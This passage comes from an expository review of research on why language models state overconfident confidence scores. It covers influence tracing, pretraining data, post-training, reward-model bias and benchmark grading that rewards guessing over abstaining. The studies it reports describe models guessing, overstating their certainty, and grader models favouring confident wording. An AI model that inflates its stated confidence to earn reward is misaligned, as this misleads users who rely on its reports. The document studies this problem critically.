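The fourth step uses gradients. Training measures how badly a model predicts a text with a quantity called the loss, $\ell$. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that loss fastest, so a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. Let $d$ be a training example and $z$ the full exchange: question, answer, confidence prompt and score. A small training step on $d$, of size $\eta$, changes the loss on $z$ by about

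$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(d)\cdot\nabla\ell(z).$$

If the two gradients point the same way, learning from $d$ also makes $z$ more probable. Xia and colleagues measure this with the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\psi(d) = \frac{\nabla\ell(d)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)}{\|\nabla\ell(d)\|\,\|\nabla\ell(z)\|}.$$

Dividing by the gradients' lengths keeps an example from scoring highly just because its gradient is large. To save computing time, the method takes gradients only for the input embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into numbers.

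The last step produces what they call the content-over-confidence ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the content example has more influence}}{\text{comparisons in which the confidence example has more influence}}.$$

Suppose there are three examples of each kind. The content examples have influences of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05, and the confidence examples have 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08. The content example at 0.20 beats all three confidence examples, the one at 0.12 beats two, and the one at 0.05 beats none. With five wins and four losses, the ratio is 5/4 = 1.25. If the largest influence were 0.90 instead of 0.20, the ratio would still be 1.25, because only the order matters. With ten examples of each kind, there are 100 comparisons per question, and the researchers add up the wins and losses over all the questions before dividing.

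The table shows their results for the three OLMo assistants. For the last column, they removed the stated score from the exchange and repeated the calculation.

| Model | Pre-training data | Post-training data | Both | Both, without the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Confidence examples won more often than content examples for OLMo2-13B, but less often for the two smaller models. Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate the language of certainty without basing its confidence on relevant content.

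The differences look smaller as percentages. OLMo2-13B's ratio of 0.78 means that content examples had the greater influence in about 44% of comparisons. Ratios of 1.16 and 1.42 correspond to about 54% and 59%.

### What the ratio measures

TracVC doesn't measure whether the training examples it finds raise or lower a model's confidence, so it doesn't support the training-data hypothesis. High influence means only that learning from the example makes the exchange more probable. Such an example could be a boast, or a careful forecast by someone whose 90% predictions come true nine times in ten. It could even be someone saying they are only 30% sure, if the rest of the sentence resembles the exchange.

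The ratio may not measure influence on the score. The loss on $z$ covers the whole exchange, and the score is only a few tokens at the end. A content example can have a high influence by making the question and answer more probable, and a confidence example can do so by making the wording of the confidence prompt more probable. The last column of the table suggests that most of the influence arises this way. When Xia and colleagues removed the score, the ratio for OLMo2-13B went from 0.78 to 0.75, and the other two changed by 0.01. A measure meant to explain the score ought to change when the score is removed, but they interpret the result as a sign that the method is robust to changes in the stated score.

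A small change to the method would test the hypothesis more directly. Zhao and colleagues' measure $L$, described above, is the model's preference for high numbers over low ones just before it writes its score. A training step on example $d$ changes $L$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(d)\cdot\nabla L.$$

A positive value means the example raises the score, and a negative one means it lowers it. Summing these values over many examples would show whether text that mentions confidence raises scores on balance, and whether it does so even for questions the model gets wrong.

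### Which examples the search finds

TracVC can only weigh the examples that its search returns, and the search favours texts that share many words with the query, especially rare words. Xia and colleagues point out that this means the search can miss a relevant text with different wording and return an irrelevant one that shares keywords. For example, a prompt that asks for "the probability that your answer is correct" shares several words with a textbook probability exercise but almost none with a forum post that says "pretty sure it's Lisbon". The confidence examples may therefore contain little of the ordinary language people use to express certainty, which is what the assertion version is about.

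The search for confidence examples also uses few distinct queries, because the confidence prompt is always the same, only the score varies, and models use few scores. If a model states 20 different scores, the search can return at most 200 different examples from each collection of text to cover all 4,817 questions. A chance feature of those documents, such as their length or format, could then push the ratio for a whole model above or below 1, so the result is less secure than the thousands of questions make it look.

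Different ways of summarizing the same influences also give conflicting results. When Xia and colleagues looked only at the most influential example for each question, more than half of these examples were confidence examples from pre-training data, for both OLMo2-13B and OLMo-7B. For OLMo-7B, this is the opposite of what its ratio of 1.16 suggests. When they averaged the influence of the ten examples, content examples had more influence in OLMo2-13B, the opposite of what its ratio of 0.78 suggests. They acknowledge the conflict and prefer the ratio because extreme values affect it less. That is reasonable for noisy measurements, but the main finding about OLMo2-13B depends on the choice of summary.

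The results also vary by question. For "Who was the person who escaped from Alcatraz?", content examples had the most influence on all three models. For "What genre is Foxy Brown?", a confidence example had an influence above 0.3 in OLMo-7B, higher than most of the influences the paper highlights.

### Whether the searched text was the training text

A more basic problem is that the comparison with pre-training data appears to use the wrong corpus for OLMo 2. Xia and colleagues searched an existing index of a corpus called Dolma v1.7, which they list as the pre-training data of all their OLMo models. However, OLMo 2's developers, at the Allen Institute for AI, describe a newer mixture called OLMo-Mix-1124, which reuses some parts of Dolma v1.7 but takes most of its text from a different collection of web pages.

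The two collections probably overlap, since both contain large amounts of the public web. But some of the pre-training examples that TracVC ranked for the OLMo 2 models may be texts those models were not trained on. The calculation would not reveal this, because one can compute a gradient for any text, whether or not the model trained on it. For a text outside the training data, a high value means only that the model's gradient for that text is similar to its gradient for the exchange.

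Xia and colleagues also searched each model's published post-training datasets and found ratios of 0.80 for OLMo2-13B and 1.72 for OLMo2-7B. These are on the same sides of 1 as the ratios from Dolma, so the post-training contrast between the two models doesn't come from using Dolma as the corpus.

That contrast is hard to explain by the training text alone. According to the paper, the two OLMo 2 models shared their pre-training corpus and their example answers, and differed only in size and in some of the later post-training data. Yet one has a ratio of 0.78 and the other 1.42. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but a single model of 13 billion parameters isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason. They also found that post-training raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others, but generally didn't move it from one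 side of 1 to the other.

Even a perfect search for influential examples would not establish that they caused the high scores. The formula estimates the effect of one small training step, while a model's behavior comes from a great many steps that build on each other. Xia and colleagues note that such estimates sometimes predict poorly how a model would behave if it were retrained without the example. They call TracVC an initial step, which seems right. Its results are compatible with the training-data hypothesis but would be much the same if the high scores had another cause.

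### Changing the text and training again

Researchers could test directly whether training text causes high confidence scores by changing the text. They would make several copies of one corpus that differ only in how writers express confidence, pre-train a separate model on each copy, and compare the models' stated scores.

In one copy of the training text, the researchers would replace the high percentages that writers give for their own certainty with a wider mix of values, and leave the wording alone. They would keep percentages that report facts, because changing those would teach the model false facts and lower its accuracy. If the model's stated confidence scores then fell, the numbers in the text would be a cause of the high scores.

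Another copy would keep the numbers but add hedges to doubtful claims and include more documents in which people say they don't know. If the assertion version is right, a model trained on this copy will express less confidence in both words and numbers.

A third copy would contain the same hedges in random places, to test whether the model learns only how often to express doubt or also when to express it. If random hedges lowered confidence as much as well-placed ones, the model would have learned to sound less sure in general. If only the well-placed hedges raised AUROC, it would also have learned something about which answers are doubtful.

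Researchers would then give each model the same post-training and measure its confidence before and after. If the base models differed but the finished assistants were equally confident, the pre-training text would have little effect on the assistants' confidence. Researchers would need to train several models on each copy of the corpus, since two models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

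*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, comes closest to this experiment. The researchers built a training corpus called SYNTH, which models generated entirely from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and some other documents. One fifth of the queries called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge instead of a confident answer. The researchers included these because a corpus made from known facts would otherwise teach a model always to answer, which is a small-scale case of the assertion version. The worked reasoning in the corpus also used special symbols to mark claims as certain or uncertain. The researchers trained four models from scratch on this text, with no separate post-training.

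The largest model had 13 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion were active at a time. When asked about 600 subjects that the corpus didn't cover, it declined to answer on 67% of them, compared with 20% for subjects in the corpus. OLMoE, a model with the same number of active parameters but trained on web text, declined on only 7%.

The comparison can't establish that hedged training text caused this large difference. OLMoE's training data probably covered many of the 600 subjects, and 81% of the checkable facts in its answers were right, so declining was less often warranted. The SYNTH model still answered a third of the time on subjects missing from its training data. In those answers, 62% of the checkable facts were right, compared with 82% on subjects its training data covered.

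The certainty symbols carried some information about accuracy. In the largest model, the source article supported 50% of the facts when symbols of certainty dominated the reasoning, and 41% when symbols of uncertainty did. The share also fell in the models with about 350 million and 600 million parameters. The smallest model, with 56 million, showed no difference in this share, although it stated slightly fewer facts when it marked itself as uncertain.

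None of the training runs changed only the language of confidence. One model trained without the worked reasoning scored 9.1 points lower on TruthfulQA, but this removed all the reasoning along with the symbols, so either could have caused the drop. No model was asked to state a numerical confidence.

SYNTH would still be a good starting point for the missing experiment. Because its text is generated, an experimenter could cut the share of hedged answers from a fifth to none, or attach the hedges to the wrong questions, without changing the underlying facts. Using SYNTH also avoids the difficulty of getting base models to state confidence scores. Two models that the researchers pre-trained on ordinary text couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers until after post-training, but the SYNTH models could follow instructions straight after pre-training. Judging by the smallest SYNTH model, the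 experiment would need models with at least a few hundred million parameters, because a smaller one may learn to say less when it is unsure without learning when it is likely to be wrong.

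## Models before and after post-training

Developers of open models often publish both a base model and the assistant they built from it. The two learned from the same pre-training text, so any difference in their confidence comes from post-training or from the prompts researchers use to test them.

Developers of commercial models seldom publish calibration figures from before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was an earlier exception. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints its plots for multiple-choice questions, in which the base model's token probabilities matched its accuracy well and the post-trained model's did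 not. The plots do not measure the confidence that GPT-4 stated.

### Six pairs of models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence in six pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and the assistant trained from it. The Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families each supplied a smaller and a larger pair. They tested each assistant twice, once in plain text, like the base model, and once in the chat format, which marks each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. Comparing the base model with the assistant in plain text shows the effect of the training alone, and comparing the assistant's two results shows the effect of the format.

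The questions came from MMLU and had four options each. In the first experiment, the researchers recorded the token probabilities for A, B, C and D. In the second, they presented each option in turn as the answer and asked for a confidence level, either as a percentage or as one of seven phrases. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) for the base models and for the assistants in chat format.

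| Model | Token probability: base | Token probability: assistant | Percentage: base | Percentage: assistant | Phrase: base | Phrase: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
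| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | **0.06** | **0.22** | **0.39** | **0.61** | **0.34** | **0.50** |

All six assistants were more accurate than their base models but worse calibrated on all three measures. Most of the increase in calibration error came from post-training. For token probabilities, post-training added 0.131 to the average expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format added another 0.027. For percentages, they added 0.156 and 0.059.

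The base models' stated confidence scores were already poor, with an average ECE of 0.39, nearly two thirds of the assistants' 0.61. Taken at face value, this means that post-training made the scores worse but didn't create the problem, which counts against the post-training version of the hypothesis as the main explanation. It also confirms that a base model with good token probabilities won't necessarily state good confidence scores.

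The contrast between 0.06 and 0.39 exaggerates that last point, though. The token probabilities for four options can't add up to more than 100%, so they average at most 25%, and exactly 25% of the options are right. Nothing limits the total when a model rates each option separately. P(True) is a fairer comparison because it also takes the options one at a time. The base models' average ECE on P(True) was 0.10. For Gemma 3 4B it was 0.02, compared with 0.46 for the model's percentages. So this base model could assess an answer quite well when it responded with a single word, but not when it responded with a number.

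### Were the base models overconfident or just confused?

Because three quarters of the rated answers are wrong, these ECEs are much higher than they would be on an ordinary test. A model that rated everything at 80% would have an ECE of 0.55 here. If it rated only the answers it had chosen and got 75% of them right, its ECE would be 0.05. The figures are comparable between models, but not with the results in earlier sections.

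A more serious problem is that the base models haven't been trained to follow instructions, so they may have ignored the question. A model that did so and picked whole numbers from 0 to 100 at random would have an ECE of about 0.31 in this experiment. Picking at random from the seven phrases would give 0.34, the same as the base models' average, so their phrases are no evidence that pre-training teaches models to sound sure. The percentages are slightly better evidence. Four of the six base models had an ECE of 0.40 or more, which random numbers alone wouldn't produce, so they probably did lean towards high numbers.

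The way the researchers extracted the percentages adds to the doubt. They did not let the models write freely. They calculated the probability of every whole number $n$ from 0 to 100 and chose the one that maximised

$$\log P(n \mid \text{prompt with the question}) - \log P(n \mid \text{prompt without it}).$$

The subtraction is meant to remove the advantage that shorter labels have, but it also removes any advantage 95 has from being a common number. This helps judge the number-frequency version, because a habit of writing 95 after any question would cancel out, and the assistants were still far too confident. But the method can also select a number that the model would almost never write. If the question raises the probability of 95 from 30% to 45% and that of 83 from 0.01% to 0.03%, the method picks 83. With a base model that only partly follows the prompt, this could easily produce scores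 that look random.

The Brier score helps to identify the base models that understood the task. Stating 25% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.188 in this experiment. Llama 3.1 70B was the only base model that did better, at 0.141, while the others scored between 0.317 and 0.447. It also had the lowest ECE of the six, 0.17. Its post-trained version had an ECE of 0.21 with plain text and 0.41 in chat format. So in the base model that most clearly understood the task, stated confidence was much closer to accuracy, and most of the error appeared after post-training and in the chat format, as the post-training explanation predicts. This is only one pair of models, but it may be more informative than the average over five base models that did worse than a constant 25%.

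The Llama assistant still gave clearly different scores to right and wrong options, but the scores were too high overall. Its Brier score of 0.250 and ECE of 0.41 together imply a resolution of at least 0.109, out of a maximum of 0.188.

### Confidence in the assistant's own answers

The chat format matters because it marks whose answer the model is rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same option in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation. Averaged over the six assistants, confidence was higher when the option was in the assistant's part, by 16 points on P(True), 18 points when confidence was given as a percentage and 27 points when it was given as a phrase.

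Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence levels for the four options should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the percentages added up to about 315%, an average of 79% per option. When they appeared as the user's, the total was about 243%. P(True) came closer to 100%, with totals of 198% and 135% respectively.

The gap also appeared in tests that didn't list answer options. When models stated their confidence as percentages, it averaged 10 points on GSM8K, 8 on TruthfulQA and 17 on a version of MMLU that showed only one answer, though it was under 2 points for some models on GSM8K. On ordinary MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave its own answers 11 points more confidence in percentages and 22 points more in phrases.

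Attributing the answer to the user removed most of what post-training had added. The assistants' average ECE for percentages fell from 0.61 to 0.43, close to the base models' 0.39. For phrases it fell from 0.50 to 0.24, which is better than the base models' 0.34. The parameters were the same in both cases, so post-training can't simply have made these models give higher scores to everything. Much of the effect seems to be tied to the assistant's role. (The wording of the prompts differed too, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and this may explain some of the gap.)

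The researchers suggest that a model gives its own answers high scores because it would not have given them unless it was confident. In ordinary use, that would be partly justified. The six assistants chose the right option 73% of the time on average, so an answer that one of them really gave is much more likely to be right than a random option, and a mean score of 79% on those answers would be only slightly too high. But in this experiment, the researchers had inserted most of the "own" answers, which the model would never have chosen. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that the label changes the score, but it overstates how overconfident the same models would be about answers they had worked out themselves.

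### How a reward model can favour high scores

The six comparisons show that post-training makes confidence worse, but they don't show which part is responsible, because each assistant had been through several kinds of training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and others attributed the problem to training on example answers and to the use of synthetic data. Other work points to the preference stage.

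At that stage, a reward model $R$ learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{rejected})\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability that people prefer the first answer. If a confident answer earns a higher reward than a doubtful one with the same content, the assistant will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

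In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on models of that period. They first compared two assistants, a Llama 3 8B model and Tulu 2 7B, with earlier versions trained only on example answers. The Llama model was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard way of training on a reward model's scores. Tulu was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the earlier versions gave confidence scores across the scale from 0 to 10. After preference training, nearly all the scores were near the top.

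The researchers then gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer. When the researchers attached low confidence scores to the preferred answers and high ones to the rejected answers, the reward models favored the rejected answers much more often than before.

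Since the answers were identical, their quality can't explain the preference. It is less clear where the reward models learned it. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no stated confidence scores, so the people who compared answers can't have directly taught the reward models to prefer "Confidence: 9" to "Confidence: 2". A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it could have learned to associate high ratings with good work during pre-training. It could also have generalised from people's dislike of hedged wording. In the first case, the bias would come from ordinary text but enter through the preference stage.

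### Two ways of correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on answers with random confidence scores attached, so that it learns to reward high scores on answers that people preferred and low scores on answers that people rejected. The method needs no new labels.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training uses its output. It removes the stated score $s$ from the reply, obtains the reward $\hat{r}$ for the answer alone, and compares it with a running average $\bar{r}$ of past rewards. The assistant then receives

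$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5),$$

with $s$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the average reward is 2. An answer with a reward of 3 earns 3.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 2.2 if it stated 10%. For an answer with a reward of 1, the results are 0.2 and 1.8. High confidence pays only on better-than-average answers.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with each method and tested them on six sets of questions. Models trained with ordinary PPO had higher ECE and lower AUROC than those trained only on example answers, though they were generally more accurate. Both corrections gave better calibration than ordinary PPO at similar accuracy. On GSM8K, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

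A control run used the same prompts as PPO-M, including the ones that asked for a confidence score, but kept the original reward model. Its calibration was worse than PPO-M's. Only the reward model differed between the two runs, so the original reward model's preference for high confidence scores must have contributed to the assistant's overconfidence.

However, the PPO-C formula wouldn't make a model fully calibrated, because the adjustment is linear in $s$, so the best score is always 0 or 100%. If an answer has a 60% chance of landing one point above the average reward and a 40% chance of landing one point below, the expected adjustment is $0.4\,(s - 0.5)$, which is largest at 100%. With a reward based on the Brier score, the best $s$ would be 60%. PPO-C also treats answers with above-average rewards as correct, but the reward model can be wrong.

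### Do people prefer confident answers?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against uncertainty in models' wording and in the human comparisons used for preference training. They asked three versions of GPT-3 to answer MMLU questions and express how certain they were. The base model and the version trained on example answers used more hedges than expressions of certainty. The version that had also been through preference training used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Llama 2 also shifted toward certainty between its base models and its assistants.

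This result counts against the assertion version of the hypothesis. If ordinary text taught models to sound sure, the base models should have preferred expressions of certainty. But the prompts asked for expressions of confidence or doubt, which models seldom produce without being asked. Across nine assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, only 5% of answers to a plain prompt contained either. The base models could have learned to hedge when the subject of certainty comes up and to say nothing about it otherwise.

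The researchers also examined four datasets of comparisons that had been used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of strong certainty were also less common in the preferred texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. In direct comparisons, people chose plain statements, such as "It's Paris", 9% more often than either hedged text or strongly worded text, such as "I'm certain it's Paris". They chose strongly worded text slightly more often than hedged text.

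Plain statements still convey certainty to readers. In a separate experiment, about 90% of participants were willing to rely on an answer that began with an expression of certainty, and nearly as many were willing to rely on a plain one. An assistant that learned to drop all markers of certainty and uncertainty would therefore still sound sure.

The differences in the datasets are small and may not show a dislike of hedging. Raters also care whether an answer is right, and hedged answers are more often wrong. In the same paper, the assistants' hedged answers to MMLU questions were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If the same is true of the preference datasets, raters who judged only accuracy would also have rejected hedged texts more often.

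The reward model's scores are stronger evidence, because there the question stayed the same and only the phrase varied. On questions about capital cities, the model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the usual loss, a difference of 5.9 predicts that people will choose the plain reply over the hedged one 99.7% of the time. People's actual preference in the datasets was only slight, so the reward model seems to have greatly amplified it.

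*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a similar difference between people and models that grade answers. The study added hedges or expressions of certainty to answers without changing their content. The added phrases did not sway human judges, who had to decide whether an answer was correct, but they did sway all five models tested as judges, including GPT-4o. When Llama 3 8B graded correct answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 95% of the plain ones but only 48% of the hedged ones. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 95% and 92%. The order of preference was the same as the reward model's, with plain statements first, then strong ones, then hedges.

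These results come from models of 2023 and 2024, and later work has broadened the explanation. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Xiao and others (2025) attribute the poor calibration to "preference collapse", in which training on preferences concentrates a model's probability on one answer and leaves too little for alternatives that may be correct. This would make token probabilities less well calibrated even if raters never saw a hedged answer.

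Training on example answers has less consistent effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) trained six models on translation, reading comprehension or maths and compared twelve measures of confidence before and after. The measures became worse at ranking good outputs above bad ones in 112 of 216 cases and better in the other 104. The direction of change could not be predicted from the original model. The study measured confidence from token probabilities and agreement between sampled outputs, not from scores the models stated, and it trained each model on only one task. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that further training always makes a model's confidence less reliable.

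### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation based on how tests are scored, which does not depend on what raters like. Most tests grade answers only as right or wrong, so a guess with a probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing someone's birthday therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", even though the chance of being right is only 1 in 365.

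A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing earns $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

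OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article accompanying the paper, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last three columns below show the points each model would earn per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
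| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of one twentieth of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a model grade each reply from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer that contains invented details.

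In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each prompt stated the credit for abstaining, which was equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9.

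The models abstained more as the penalties rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. All four would have done better there by never answering. This is evidence that newer models are overconfident, and it doesn't depend on their stating a percentage, because the rules specified how sure a model had to be to answer. The grading explanation doesn't fully account for this result, because the models kept guessing even when it lowered their scores. Either training had made guessing a habit or the models misjudged their chances of being right.

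Kalai and colleagues also used the test to show how grading can discourage methods that reduce errors. They had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy under ordinary grading, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under the open rubric, the same method raised every model's score at each of the three penalties. With no penalty, a version that picked the better of the two answers also did better than a single answer.

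### A bias in the data or in the objective

According to the grading argument, the cause is the objective, meaning what is rewarded during training or when developers choose a model, and not the content of the data. Developers can correct a bias in the data by changing the examples, but a model can learn to guess even from perfect examples if the objective rewards guessing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training also has an objective that produces errors from perfect data. Let err be the share of a base model's statements that are false. Let $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ be its error rate when its own probabilities are used to sort an even mix of true statements and random falsehoods. Then

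$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements that would be plausible, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the second term is tiny. Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small as well. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore state many false ones. In a simplified setting, the researchers show that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong.

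They conclude that removing errors from the text and adding admissions of ignorance would not solve most of the problem, but their theorem implies that the data matters more than this suggests. The 20% counts only examples that give an answer, as a share of all examples. If each birthday appeared once and half of those entries said "unknown" instead, the lower bound on the error rate would fall by about half. The paper also proves that a well-calibrated model can reach an error rate close to this bound. More admissions of ignorance in the text would therefore let a model make fewer false statements, as the assertion version of the hypothesis suggests.

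Preference training mixes bias from the data with bias from the objective, because the human comparisons are data, but the scores of a reward model trained on them become the objective for the next stage. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the grading argument to this objective, arguing that if the reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, training will favour detailed inventions. In a control run, Leng and colleagues corrected the objective without collecting any new human judgements, and the stated confidence scores improved.

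The grading argument has less experimental support. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the original work as "entirely theoretical". The 2026 version adds tests of finished models, but neither paper's main argument rests on training two copies of a model under different grading rules and comparing their confidence. OpenAI also accepts in its article that evaluations don't cause false answers directly. The argument is that they do so indirectly, because developers keep the data, methods and models that score well, and those that encourage guessing score better. Developers can resist this pressure. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions, which slightly lowered its accuracy.

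Another reply is that developers could keep the current scoring but report more information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose adding a calibration score to every set of benchmark results, which they consider compatible with penalties for errors. One advantage is that this score would cover stated confidence, which the usual tests don't measure.

The largest gap in the grading argument is that it doesn't explain why models seldom report low confidence. Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model answers "Canberra" when it could say "I don't know", but not why it adds "95% confident". A grader that looks only at the answer would give the same point to "Canberra, 30% confident".

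The gap narrows when the grader is a language model that penalizes hedging. Llama 3 8B, which failed about half of the hedged right answers, passed 53% of the wrong answers that were stated plainly but only 13% of the wrong answers that were hedged. A model graded this way scores better if it leaves out its doubts, however likely its answer is to be right. With Llama 3 70B as the grader, the advantage of leaving them out was much smaller, at 3 percentage points for right answers and 8 for wrong ones.

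## Training models to give low scores

If training caused models to give high scores, more training should be able to change that. Researchers have tried training models on examples with lower scores and rewarding them for scores that match their accuracy.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) first demonstrated this in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They measured GPT-3's accuracy on many types of arithmetic question. Then they trained it further on about 10,000 of its own answers, using its accuracy on each question's type as the confidence score. If GPT-3 got 12% of one type of subtraction question right, they gave every answer of that type a score of 12%.

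The training questions covered only addition and subtraction, and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 21%. Its median accuracy was 65% on a test set of questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. It gave higher confidence scores on these easier questions, but they were still too low. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 16 points, compared with 31 for a baseline that gave every answer the same score, chosen using the training questions. On multiplication and division, the baseline did better, with an average gap of 8.5 points compared with GPT-3's 19.

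The trained model seemed to state only percentages that had appeared in its training examples. But putting 50 examples in a prompt worked almost as well as training on 10,000. Fifty examples can hardly teach a model which sums it gets wrong, so GPT-3 probably had some of that information already. Lin and colleagues also conclude that its calibration relied on what it had learned in pre-training.

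### A reward for matching confidence to accuracy

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. The usual reward is $z$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. Their method, RLCR, gives an answer with stated confidence $c$ the reward

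$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected value of the confidence term is

$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

The stated score $c$ affects only the $(c-p)^2$ term, which is smallest when $c = p$. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. When $c = p$, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

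The researchers tested this on the base model Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The last column shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
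| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

A model that always states 100% has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an error rate of 37%, so it must have stated 100% almost every time, even though its training had not asked for any confidence scores. Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading does not explain why a model would add a high score to its guess. In this case, a reward for right answers alone was enough to push the scores up, possibly because this kind of training tends to make a model's most probable outputs even more probable, and these may include the score it already gave most often.

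The rise was small, though, because the base model's ECE and accuracy already imply a mean confidence of about 93%. Random scores would average 50%, so the base model's scores were clearly skewed high. This is evidence against post-training being the only cause, unless the pre-training text already included assistant-style conversations.

RLCR's ECE of 0.03 makes its confidence scores look better than they were. Stating 62% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. The answer's average token probability, taken from the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's scores did, with an AUROC of 0.72.

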